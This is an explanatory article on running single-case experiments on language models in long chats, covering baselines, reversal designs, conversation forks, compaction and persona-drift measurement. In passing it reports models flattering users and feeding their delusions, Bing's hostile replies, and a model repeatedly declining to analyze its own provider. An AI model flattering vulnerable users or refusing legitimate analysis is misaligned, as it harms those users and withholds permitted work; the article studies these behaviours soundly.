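# Single-case experiments on language models in long interactions

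## What a single-case experiment is and why long chats invite one

In a single-case experiment, a researcher measures one case many times, changes the conditions along the way, and compares the case with itself instead of with a separate control group. In behavior analysis, the branch of psychology where the method developed, the case has usually been a person. It can also be one long conversation with a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), one AI agent with its stored memory, or one user together with a chatbot. The measurements taken before the change are the baseline. A phase is an unbroken run of measurements under one condition. By convention, A stands for a baseline phase and B for a phase under the condition of interest. If the behavior changes each time the researcher changes the condition, behavior analysts say there is a functional relation, their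 term for a causal effect.

An episode from February 2023 shows why someone would run a single-case experiment on a chatbot. Microsoft had added one to its search engine, Bing, a little over a week before Prakash (2023) reported in *Fortune* that some users found it moody. Prakash also repeated a *Washington Post* account of a chat in which Bing described itself as "betrayed and angry" on learning that its user was a journalist. GeekWire reported that a conversation with Bing unsettled Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* so much that he could not sleep. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, said that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or depart from its intended tone. The company thought one cause was that very long sessions confuse the model. It then limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one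 reply as a turn, and told users to clear the conversation after each session. It added that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

Microsoft may well have been right about length, but the reports could not show it. Nobody had a baseline, meaning a record of how Bing replied earlier in the same chats, measured on the same scale. Nobody had defined the outcome either. "Moody" and "repetitive" are different complaints, and there was no rule for counting either one. There was also no comparison to separate the effect of length from that of subject matter, and someone who talks to a search engine for hours probably asks stranger things than someone looking for a recipe. Finally, no one ran the same conversation again to see whether the same thing happened.

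The cap was a change of condition, but a drop in odd replies after it could have had other causes. Within about a week, Microsoft had raised the limit to six turns, added a switch between "precise" and "creative" replies, and mentioned daily improvements to the product.

### Origins and logic

*Randomization Inference When N Equals One* (2023) traces medical experiments on single patients to 1950, when Quin and colleagues gave arthritis patients a randomly chosen treatment at each of several visits. Doctors call this an N-of-1 trial. It is appealing because a group average does not show whether a drug works for a particular patient.

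In psychology, the standard reference is Murray Sidman's *Tactics of Scientific Research* (1960). Sidman advised researchers to wait until measurements under one condition have become fairly consistent before changing it, because a change is easier to see when the earlier measurements are stable. The textbook chapter *Single-Subject Research* calls this the steady state strategy. Baer, Wolf and Risley (1968) extended this approach to applied problems in *Some current dimensions of applied behavior analysis*. They proposed two ways to show that a treatment caused an improvement, and *Clinical Animal Behaviour*, a review of treatments for problem behavior in animals, still recommends both. One is to withdraw the treatment and see whether the behavior goes back to what it was. The other, for cases where withdrawal is impractical or unethical, is to introduce the treatment in one setting at a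 time and see whether behavior changes only in that setting.

The reasoning has three steps: prediction, verification and replication. Suppose an operator instructs a chatbot to act as a formal tutor. After every few exchanges, the researcher asks a fixed question, called a probe, and a second language model, called a judge model, scores the reply for formality from 0 to 10. The researcher uses the baseline scores to predict what the next scores would be if nothing changed. The researcher then has the user write in slang, and the scores fall. To verify the prediction, the researcher drops the slang. If the scores climb back to the old level, that is evidence that they would have stayed there without the slang. The researcher then brings the slang back, and a second fall replicates the first. One fall could be a coincidence, but for all three changes to be coincidences, something else would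 have to shift the scores each time the researcher added or removed the slang.

How good the prediction is depends on the shape of the baseline, and three features matter. Level is the average within a phase. Trend is the slope of the best-fitting straight line. Variability is how far the scores scatter around that line. Here are three invented baselines of five probes each, all with the same level:

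| Baseline scores | Level | Trend per probe | Largest distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 9, 8, 9, 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 8 | −1 | 0 |
| 10, 5, 9, 6, 10 | 8 | +0.1 | 2.9 |

Suppose the five scores after the slang begins are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Compared with the first baseline, they show a clear drop. Compared with the second, they show no effect, because the scores keep falling by one point per probe as they did before, even though the average has gone from 8 to 3. With the third baseline, the first score of 5 would not be evidence of an effect, because the tutor had already scored 5 before the slang began, and the researcher would have to wait for the later scores to judge.

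### What changes in a model during a chat, and what does not

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and don't change in an ordinary conversation. It produces a reply piece by piece, drawing each next word at random from the options its training allows. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that, unless someone intervenes inside the model, a reply depends on the weights, the context and the random draw. The context is the text the model receives, and the context window is the most text it can take in at once. The context usually begins with a system prompt, in which the company or developer running the chatbot sets out its role and rules.

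If a model with fixed weights behaves differently at turn 80 than at turn 5, and the difference is not due to chance, the text it receives has changed. Usually the conversation has just grown longer, but software around the model can also change the text. When a conversation outgrows the context window, many systems replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. The summary may weaken, strengthen or omit a rule from turn 3. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that keep summarizing their own records, where the strength of a stored preference can drift a little further from the original with each rewriting. Stored memory also adds text, because the system saves notes from one session and supplies them in the next. A new conversation is therefore a fresh start only if it includes no such notes.

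Because replies involve a random draw, two identical copies of a model can answer the same question differently, and a single strange answer may be an unlucky draw. Schulz and Scheuber therefore insist on comparing repeated runs and never single replies.

### Why before and after is not enough

The simplest design, called AB, has one baseline phase and one treatment phase. Daza (2026), in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*, writes it as a string of zeros and ones, such as (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1) for two measurements without the treatment and then four with it. Most anecdotes about chatbots have this form at best. For example, a user might report that the chatbot was fine until they switched on the memory feature, and then it got weird. This design is weak because the condition changes only once, and many other things can change at the same moment.

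Behavior analysts call an outside event of this kind a history threat. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* gives the example of a program to help people stop smoking that starts just as cigarettes go up in price. For language models, the equivalent is an unannounced update. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface in October 2025, in 20-turn chats with a simulated user who held delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They compared their results with an earlier benchmark that had used the same 14 opening prompts in August. The ratio of behavior such as flattery and feeding the delusion to behavior such as pushing back was about ten to one in August and had flipped by October. The name of that model version ended in "latest", so its users had some warning that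 it might change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) is more worrying because it used a version of GPT-4o with a fixed date in its name. A measure of coupling that had averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The study attributes this to a silent update, which it considers the only plausible explanation. That is an inference by elimination, and eight exact zeros could also point to a fault in the test software. Either way, anyone who had switched on a memory feature on June 1 would have mistaken the change for a large effect of that feature.

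A model's behavior can change over a conversation without any particular event causing it. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that models assigned a strong or moderate persona show it less and less as a conversation goes on, while their answers to questions about themselves stay the same. Anything a researcher introduces halfway through such a conversation will seem to have weakened the persona. This steady decline is the second baseline in the table above, and a researcher can avoid the error by measuring long enough beforehand to see it.

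Measuring a behavior can change it. People who keep a diary of their smoking, for example, may smoke less. Measurement affects a chatbot more directly, because each probe and its answer become part of the context from which the model produces its next reply. If a researcher asks a chatbot tutor ten times how formal it is, that context will include ten statements about formality.

Selection is another problem, because people save and publish the chats that went wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them recruited through a support group and some already known from the news. This sample is well suited to showing what such conversations look like, but it cannot show how often long chats go this way or what caused these ones to. Selection can also occur within a single chat.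 If a user changes a setting right after an unusually odd reply, the next reply will probably be less odd even if the setting has no effect.

### Three different claims

"The model changed" can mean at least three things, which need different measures and often get mixed up.

Persona drift is a change in a model's manner or character over an interaction, relative to its assigned or default persona. A model assigned the role of a formal tutor has drifted if it slides into slang, even if every answer stays correct. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself.

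A memory effect is a difference that information from past sessions makes to later answers. The user may want it, as when a chatbot stops suggesting steak to a vegetarian. It may also outlast its cause. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent a self-description that favored quick, decisive answers, let it store memories under that description, and then restored the original, cautious one. The untouched agent scored 2.0 for decisiveness, the edited agent 7.0, and the restored agent 5.4, so 68% of the shift remained. The experiment was small, with five tasks and one family of models, but it shows why an effect can persist after the condition that caused it is removed, which behavior analysts call carryover.

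Value change, the strongest of the three claims, means a lasting change in how a system chooses between competing goals when it faces the same choice again. The weights stay fixed, so the change has to be in the context or the stored memory. In the simulation *MicroVerse* (2026), agents keep a profile of their own values, moral boundaries and goals, which they can rewrite after important events, and the software records the profile at fixed intervals. These records form a proper time series, but only of what the agent writes about its values. To show value change, a researcher would have to offer the agent the same choice before and after the supposed change, say between finishing a payment on time and checking a suspicious invoice, and find that it chooses differently and keeps doing so.

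### How far AI research has taken up the method

As of December 2026, no published study with a language model as the case appears to call itself a single-case experiment, a single-subject experiment or an N-of-1 trial. Two papers use similar labels. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, offers a "qualitative single-case analysis" of an 86-turn dialogue in which a commercial model readily analyzed other companies but kept declining to analyze its own provider. Lee controlled no conditions, picked sessions because they showed the pattern, and pressed the model over its contradictions during the chat, so either the selection or the pressing could explain the result. Lee makes no causal claim. *When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes a "single-subject" study, but the subject is the user, one of the two authors, who began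 handing decisions over to the chatbot within 48 hours of finishing an elaborate set of prompts. Cheng and Song did not plan it as an experiment.

AI also has other roles in single-case research. In *Effects of a ChatGPT-Assisted Writing Intervention on the Productive Writing Skills*, by Hoff, Grünke and colleagues, the cases are students with learning disabilities whose treatment includes feedback from ChatGPT. In *AI-Based Evaluation of Intervention Effects in Single-Case Designs*, a conference paper from April 2026, the model Claude reads 80 simulated AB graphs. Claude was at least 85% accurate at identifying phase lengths, trends and true effects, but did worse when the data had a trend or scattered widely.

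Research on long interactions mostly compares groups of conversations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), a typical example, compares six conditions across four models and two strengths of persona, with 25 repetitions of each combination, for a total of 1,200 separate 28-turn conversations. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them, and found that most used an identical copy of the machine as the control. Such a control is impossible with people, and its availability for machines is a good reason why AI researchers have felt little need for single-case designs.

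The nearest thing to a single-case experiment began, like the Bing affair, with an odd chat. In February 2026 an always-on agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, started referring to Paul as someone else. It had just been through a series of automated "heartbeat" checks, and the first theory was that these had crowded out the persona. Fraile Navarro (2026) tested that theory in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* and found no failures in 46 trials that kept the persona in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the incident. The failure instead came from a software quirk that supplied the persona only on the first turn of each session. Reproducing the quirk brought back at least one sign of the failure in 37 of 40 sessions, compared with none of 20 in which the persona stayed in place.

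Most of that evidence compares separate sessions. In one part of the study, however, Fraile Navarro supplied the persona, withheld it and then restored it within the same conversation. In all five conversations, the agent treated Paul as a third party when the persona was withheld and spoke as Paul again when it was restored. This is the order of conditions in a reversal design. But the result rests on one reply without the persona and one after its return, which are too few to show a level, let alone a trend. The study also never withdrew the persona a second time.

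## Choosing the comparison: many fresh runs, copies of one conversation, or one continuing case

The obvious objection to a single-case experiment on a language model is that it is unnecessary, because a researcher can observe what happens both with and without the condition of interest. A patient can either take a drug or not, so only one of the two potential outcomes ever happens. With a model, a researcher can start a thousand conversations, or copy one conversation at turn 80 and continue it under both conditions. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) uses this ability to generate both outcomes from the same starting text to build test data for statistical methods.

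Researchers can often settle a question by running many fresh conversations or by copying the one they are studying. A single-case experiment is then a slow way to get weaker evidence. But the three approaches estimate different quantities, and researchers cannot copy some of the cases they care about.

### Three comparisons and what each one estimates

In the first approach, the researcher starts many independent conversations and applies the condition to a random half of them. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the average treatment effect. The experiment on persona reminders with 1,200 conversations used this design, which suits a company deciding whether to give every user a reminder. But an average effect near zero could mean that the condition does nothing, or that it raises scores in half the conversations and lowers them in the other half.

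The second approach uses forks, which are copies of a conversation or agent state at one point that the researcher can continue separately from the original. Some copies continue with the condition and some without it, and the difference between the two groups estimates the condition's effect given their shared history. In *Bridge Evidence* (2026), for example, the researchers delete one of ten search results at one step of an agent's search, reuse the log of everything before that step, and let the agent continue. They attribute any change in what the agent does next solely to the missing document.

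That attribution is safe only if chance can't explain the difference. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) notes that resampling one of an agent's decisions also resamples every later one. Shah therefore continues from the same step many times and compares the two distributions of outcomes. Setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero does not remove this variation on a company's servers, because the arithmetic there varies slightly with how many requests the machine handles together. A model on the researcher's own computer did replay exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

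The third approach follows one case and averages over its periods, such as sessions or days. Daza calls the quantity the average period treatment effect. Let Aₜ be 1 if the condition is on in period t and 0 if it is off, and let Yₜ₊₁ be the outcome that follows. Let Āₜ₋₁ stand for the whole sequence of conditions in earlier periods. The effect in one period is then

δₜ₊₁ = E[ Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) ],

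where E means the average over all the earlier sequences that the randomization could have produced, given the outside influences on the case. The average period treatment effect over m periods is

APTE = (1/m) × (δ₂ + δ₃ + … + δₘ₊₁).

This is an average over the periods of one case, while the average treatment effect is an average over many cases, and the two can differ greatly.

The approaches can disagree even when each is carried out perfectly. Take the formal tutor whose user sometimes writes in slang, and suppose that its formality depends on the current period and the one before it, with these invented scores:

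| Slang in the previous period? | Score without slang now | Score with slang now | Effect of slang now |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Yes | 6 | 4 | −2 |

Forking a conversation without slang gives an effect of −3, and forking one that already contains slang gives −2. If the researcher flips a coin before every period, half the periods follow slang and half do not, so the average period treatment effect is −2.5. If the researcher instead runs a long phase without slang and then a long phase with it, the scores settle at 8 and 4, a difference of −4. For such designs, Daza suggests comparing only the stable part of each phase, after the condition has taken full effect. All four answers are correct, so researchers have to state which one they are reporting.

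How often to switch therefore depends on which effect the researcher wants to estimate. Guo and Liang (2026), in *Experimental Design When N Equals One*, work this out for a model in which effects add up and vanish after K periods. Among designs that switch at random, flipping a coin every period is best for estimating the effect at one particular delay. For estimating the cumulative effect of leaving the condition on, fixed blocks should last about K − 1 + √(K − 1) periods, or six periods if K is five. In a chat, K could be very large, because earlier messages stay in the context until the software removes or summarizes them.

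Estimating the average for one case also requires assumptions that forks mostly avoid. Daza assumes that the process linking condition and outcome stays the same, that the outcome varies around a constant level, and that only a limited stretch of history matters. An unannounced model update violates the first assumption, and a steadily fading persona violates the second. Even in a well-run trial, the result can depend on the choice of statistical model. When Daza and colleagues ran a trial on themselves, sleeping four hours or less seemed to raise one author's blood glucose slightly (p = 0.023), but the effect was no longer statistically significant after they revised the model (p = 0.66).

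### Forking real coding sessions

The best example of forking so far is *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studies persona drift. For the study, 29 people donated 57 long recorded sessions of their work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The sessions range from 28 to 2,484 user turns, and 48 are software engineering sessions. At chosen points, the researchers sent a model the session's text up to that point and asked it to set the coding aside and answer one probe, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They saved the reply and discarded the fork, so no probe could affect a later one.

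A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to an AI assistant's usual manner. A reply that disclaimed personal preferences would get a 3, and one that picked Python would get a 0. Because a long context might change replies whatever it contained, the researchers also put every probe to a copy in which meaningless filler text of the same length and pattern of turns replaced the session. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. A positive gap means the real session moved the model away from its usual manner.

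Ding and colleagues first tested 23 models from ten organizations on a single session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, with 12 measurement points. On the five probes closest to coding, 17 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Average gaps over the 12 points ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 120B. Kimi K2.6 had a gap of 1.00 but was measured at only one point. Claude Opus 4.1, from the same company as Haiku, had a gap of −0.05. On factual questions such as 7 times 8, 21 of 22 models had a gap of exactly zero, so the session had not degraded their replies in general.

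Those 23 models all read a transcript in which a Claude model had written the replies. For most of them, the experiment therefore measured how much they adopted another model's manner. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test drift in a long session that each model had produced itself.

They then ran Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions and found an average gap of 0.165, with individual sessions ranging from −0.13 to 0.36. On a subset of ten sessions, the gap was 0.62 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.04 for Opus 4.8. Newer models tested in September 2026 also varied, with gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

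#### When the shift begins

"Drift" suggests a slow slide, but that is not what happened. For four Claude models, the researchers sampled the start of the long session more densely, with 25 replies per context at each point:

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
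| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |

Most of Sonnet 4.5's gap appeared after a single step, and across the 57 sessions the gap shrank slightly after the first checkpoint. In a single-case experiment, a researcher who took a baseline over the first 100 steps of Sonnet 4.5's session and then looked for a change would probably have seen a fairly flat line and concluded that the persona was stable. The filler control revealed the shift because it provided a comparison from outside the session.

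#### What compaction did

Compaction removes old messages, but it did little to restore the original manner. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.019). The whole interval lies within the ±0.08 range that Ding and colleagues had chosen in advance as too small to matter.

The result is good evidence that compaction does not eliminate the shift. It is weaker evidence that compaction has no effect on it, because the average gap was only 0.165 and a drop of 0.074 would remove nearly half of that. The result also compares two points in time, since nobody continued a copy of the same session without the compaction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) report in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that Min and colleagues came closer to doing this. At each of 590 compaction points, Min and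 colleagues continued an agent both from the new summary and from a less compacted history, three to five times each.

#### The anchor and its placebo

Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the shift with an "anchor", a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens (word fragments). It reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and shows it how to answer with a bare one-line command. On ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the average score rose from 1.54 without the anchor to 2.91 with it. A placebo exchange of the same shape, about unit conversions, raised the score to 2.00, so an exchange unrelated to persona produced about a third of the improvement.

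The other two thirds depended on what the anchor said, but that is unsurprising, because a model that has just read that it has no preferences will naturally do well on a question about its favorite programming language. In a separate test of strict output formats, where the anchor did not give away the answer, Sonnet 5 complied 82.1% of the time without help, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with the placebo. Without the placebo, the researchers could easily have credited the improvement with the anchor to a restored persona. The anchor's effect on the persona probes was still strong about 100 messages later, which would be a problem in any design that needs an effect to fade.

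#### When judges disagree

The measured drift in Sonnet 5 over the 57 sessions depends on the judge. The average gap was 0.166 with the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and −0.116 with a GPT judge, which would mean real sessions made the replies more assistant-like than filler did. The consensus of five judges from different model families was 0.037, about 1% of the scale. Combining only the Claude and GPT judges gave 0.025, with an interval that included zero.

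The differences between models are better supported. All five judges ranked Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Another test, which needed no judge, required the model to output one command on a single line with no introduction. Across three sessions, the real context lowered compliance in four Claude models by 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points compared with filler. One of these was Opus 4.1, which had shown no drift on the probes. So there is good evidence that real sessions change some models' behavior, but the average of 0.165 should not be taken at face value.

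Small samples also caused problems. With five replies per context, DeepSeek V3 had a gap of −1.00 under both judges. With 125, the gap was 0.44 under one judge and 0.54 under the other. Part of the first result came from a provider that returned empty replies, and the second run used a different provider. Even so, a single pair of forks provides a comparison but too little data to show a reliable difference.

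### What a fork comparison identifies

A fork comparison identifies the combined effect of everything that differs between the copies. In this experiment, the real session had a topic, tool output, a user with a purpose, and earlier replies in a particular style, and the filler had none of these. To narrow down the cause, Ding and colleagues shuffled the real session in one test and replaced it with an unrelated session in another. Both versions shifted the replies about as much as the original did, with differences from the original of 0.018 and 0.013 and intervals that included zero. Ding and colleagues therefore attribute the shift to real agentic context in general rather than to the history of any one session. Their study doesn't support attributing a change in an agent's manner to a particular event, such as an argument at turn 300.

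The size of the gap also depends on the reference. It was 0.20 against filler and 0.68 against an empty context, so most of the difference between a fresh chat and a long coding session seems to appear even when the long text is meaningless. Comparing the session only with a fresh chat would have given an effect more than three times as large, but that effect would have included the influence of context length as well as content.

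The forks also ended after one reply, so they cannot show how a shifted manner would have affected the rest of the session. For an agent that acts on files or accounts, measuring later effects depends on where the researcher makes the copy. Suppose an agent writes a wrong price into a file at step 40 and sends a wrong invoice at step 60. If a researcher copies the agent at step 60 and deletes the mistake from its message history, the file still contains the wrong price. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that such a fork estimates only the direct effect of what the agent sees. To estimate the total effect of the mistake, including the damage to the file, the researcher has to fork before step 40.

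Copies can also match each other but differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested their own snapshot software on 24 states of a simulated task, with a fixed program choosing the actions instead of a model. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when the tools failed 20% of the time. The software had not saved the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that position, every difference disappeared. Comparing copies only with each other would have missed the fault, so a researcher should first continue an unaltered copy and check it against the original.

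### When copying is impossible or not enough

A consumer chatbot can keep memories, hidden instructions and other settings on the company's servers. A user who pastes an old conversation into a new chat copies only the visible text. The model may also have changed in the meantime. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agents' runs, treats re-running a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment. The provider that Ding and colleagues had used for DeepSeek V3 withdrew the model before they could repeat their test.

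A human user can't be copied along with the conversation, so someone who has read one version of a reply will remember it while reading the other. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) offers a partial substitute by building simulated users from recorded coding sessions, and tests how closely their replies resemble those of the real users. These simulated users can be copied freely, but the experiment then shows how the model behaves with a simulator rather than with a real person.

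Copying an agent that acts in the world can duplicate its actions. If the agent is about to pay an invoice, for example, the original and the copy may both pay it. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys, only 27 offer any way to roll back what an agent has done, and ways to undo outside effects such as payments are rarer still. Researchers can avoid duplicate effects by giving the copy recorded tool results instead of live ones, which *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls mock replay. But *Tokengeist* (2026) notes that a recorded result remains valid only if the copy makes the same tool call as the original. The method therefore fails once the copy makes a different call, which is often what the researcher wants to see.

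Copies cost more the longer each one has to run. Ding and colleagues paid $17.58 for one set of 300 single replies, but for an agent that works for a week, ten copies under each of two conditions would need 20 weeks of agent time. Using fewer copies is risky even on short tasks. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) ran matched branches of a coding agent to see whether saving its state at a given point shortened recovery from a later failure. They could not control the random seed, so they ran every comparison twice. In 5 of 24 cases the direction of the result was too unstable to trust, so they ran the comparison a third time.

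Researchers who can copy an agent sometimes still need to follow the original. A fork taken on Monday shows what a memory feature does given Monday's history, but not what it does to the same agent over a month in which the agent's own earlier answers become part of its memory. To learn that, the researcher has to switch the feature on and off in the continuing case or let copies run for the whole month. Forks can still help with measurement. The researcher could change the conditions in the live case and put every probe to a copy that is then discarded, so that the probes never enter the original agent's memory. This combination is a proposal, since Ding and colleagues changed nothing in the sessions they probed.

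### Matching the design to the question

| Question | What the researcher can do | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Does a reminder reduce persona drift in conversations generally? | Start many new conversations | Random assignment of fresh conversations |
| Did this conversation's content change the reply at turn 80? | Copy the full context | Forks at turn 80, with several replies each, plus filler and unrelated conversations as controls |
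| Did an early mistake cause an agent's later failure? | Restore files, memory and running processes | Forks from before the mistake, after checking an unaltered copy against the original run |
| Does a memory feature change the answers in this account? | Switch the feature on and off, but not copy the account | Single-case experiment that alternates conditions session by session |
| Does a condition change the persona in this continuing conversation? | Add and remove the condition, if its effect fades | Reversal design, with probes on discarded forks where possible |
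| Does a new rule permanently change how agents choose? | Introduce it in several agents, but not undo its effect | Multiple-baseline design with staggered starting dates |
| Does a chatbot's behavior affect this user? | Change the chatbot, but not reset the person | Single-case experiment with the user and chatbot together as the case |
| Why did this one past chat go wrong? | Read the log only | None; the log can suggest a cause to test |

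## Turning an observation into a repeated measurement

Suppose someone who has used the formal tutor for a month complains that it "stopped sounding like itself". A researcher can't plot that complaint on a graph because it doesn't specify which replies changed, what the tutor used to sound like, or how different it would have to sound to count as a change. Two users could agree with the complaint while one means slang and the other means a colder tone.

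### Defining the outcome

An operational definition describes a behavior by what an observer must see or count to record it. For the tutor, the researcher might choose "the formality, from 0 to 10, of the tutor's answer to a fixed question about homework". The word "itself" also needs a reference point, which could be the tutor's own answers during the baseline or the manner the system prompt specifies. If the tutor was already sloppy during the baseline, its later answers could match its baseline answers and still violate the system prompt.

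In their study of coding sessions, Ding and colleagues defined persona drift as an observable change in the manner of a model's replies compared with its replies in matched contexts. They did not assume that the model has a lasting identity, so their claim is limited to what other people can check.

A scale also needs examples of each score, especially near the boundaries between scores. On the 0-to-3 scale, one reply got a 3 after the model denied having favorite programming languages "in the way humans do", then offered what it found interesting about different ones. Another reply got a 2 after the model opened with the same denial and offered what it appreciated about them. The published examples stop after 200 characters, so the difference may come later in the replies. Two careful scorers could easily disagree if they saw only the openings.

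Researchers can also borrow an existing scale. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, models played students with ADHD, and judge models filled in 18 items from a clinical questionnaire, for a total score between 0 and 54. Psychologists have validated the questionnaire with people, but that doesn't guarantee it works on chat transcripts.

### Choosing when to measure

The unit of time can be a turn, a block of turns, a session, or a step taken by an agent, and it should match the condition being studied. A memory feature supplies notes from past sessions, so the session is the natural unit for studying it. If an agent works for hours without a message from its user, measuring by user turns would miss nearly everything the agent does.

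Single replies are often too short to score. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* used non-overlapping blocks of four turns, each with two replies from the model playing the student. *Stable Personas* took measurements at turns 6, 12 and 18, but each time the judges rated the whole conversation so far. Suppose a model's true level is 20 for the first twelve turns and 14 for the last six. A judge who weighs all turns equally will rate the whole conversation 18, so a drop of 6 will look like a drop of 2. Overlap also makes neighboring scores more similar than the behavior they measure, so a single-case experiment needs separate blocks.

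A late baseline can miss much of a shift, as with Sonnet 4.5's coding session. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, the average score in conversations without reminders fell from 27.5 at turn 4 to 7.6 at turn 28, and about 8 points of that drop occurred between turns 4 and 8.

### Fixing the question

The researcher can score the tutor's ordinary replies or its answers to a probe. Ordinary replies show how the tutor behaves in normal use, but their subject changes, and a tutor may sound less formal because the student has started talking about football. A probe holds the question constant. Repeating it in identical words many times within one conversation can lead the model to copy its earlier answer, so researchers often prepare paraphrases.

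Paraphrases have to measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to share the task or rubric, any inserted material, the answer format, the reasoning level and the scoring method. Small differences in wording can still change the scores. When Ding and colleagues dropped the request to set the coding aside, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score in the real session rose from 0.66 to 0.92, and its score on the question about its favorite programming language rose from 0.30 to 1.20. The difference between real and filler contexts remained because they dropped the request from both.

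A single-case experiment needs the same protection. The researcher should choose the wordings in advance and use each one equally often in every phase. Otherwise, a wording that happens to draw formal answers could appear mostly in the baseline, and the difference it causes could be mistaken for an effect of the slang.

### Two kinds of noise

If the tutor's reply scores 8 for formality on Monday and 6 on Tuesday, part of the difference may come from random sampling, since a second reply on Monday might also have scored 6. The rest is variation in the case over time. Different text precedes Tuesday's reply, so the tutor's replies may be less formal on average.

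Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes a similar split for benchmark tests, separating variation among repeated answers to one question from variation across questions. If measurement points take the place of questions, and the researcher averages k replies at each point, the variance of one plotted score is

Var(score) = σ²(time) + σ²(reply) / k.

Here σ²(reply) is the variance among replies sampled at one moment, and σ²(time) is the variance of the case's true average from one moment to the next. With invented values of 4 for replies and 1 for time, the result is:

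| Replies per point (k) | Variance of one plotted score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.0 |

More replies reduce only the part that comes from the random draw. However many the researcher samples, the variance never falls below 1.

Suppose a researcher can collect only 20 replies in a phase and wants to estimate its level. If the points vary independently, the phase average has a variance of 5/20, or 0.25, with one reply at each of 20 points, 0.40 with four replies at each of five points, and 1.20 with all 20 replies at a single point. Points close together usually resemble each other, which behavior analysts call autocorrelation, so the advantage of spreading them out is smaller than these figures suggest. But it is always a mistake to treat 20 replies from one moment as 20 observations of the phase, because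 they show precisely what the tutor would do at that moment and very little about the rest of the week.

With only one reply per point, the researcher can't tell the two kinds of noise apart. Sampling k replies from forks at some of the points makes it possible to estimate each one. The variance among replies at the same point estimates σ²(reply). Subtracting σ²(reply)/k from the variance of the point averages within a stable phase then estimates σ²(time). Wang notes that researchers usually can't measure σ²(reply) in people, because people remember their earlier answers.

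### Four kinds of measure

| Measure | Example for the formal tutor | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from a fixed rule | Contractions and slang words per 100 words | A word list and a short program |
| Judge score | Formality from 0 to 10 | A rubric, a judge model and a check against people |
| Embedding distance | How far an answer has moved from the baseline answer | An embedding model and baseline answers |
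| Activation reading | How close the model's internal state is to its usual assistant state | Access to the model's internals |

A count is repeatable because the same text always gives the same number. But it measures only one feature, so counting contractions would miss a tutor that turned sarcastic while still writing formal English. Still, counts can reveal changes that a judge's rubric leaves out. Claude Opus 4.1 showed no drift on Ding and colleagues' judged probes, but when they asked it for a single command, its typical reply was 7.9 times as long after the real session as after filler.

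Judge scores can cover tone, sarcasm and other things that are hard to count. Asking the model to rate itself would take less work, but it would have missed the fading personas in *Stable Personas*. Between turns 6 and 18, models with a strong ADHD persona raised their self-ratings by an average of 0.20 points on a 36-point scale, while outside judges lowered their ratings of the models by 3.50.

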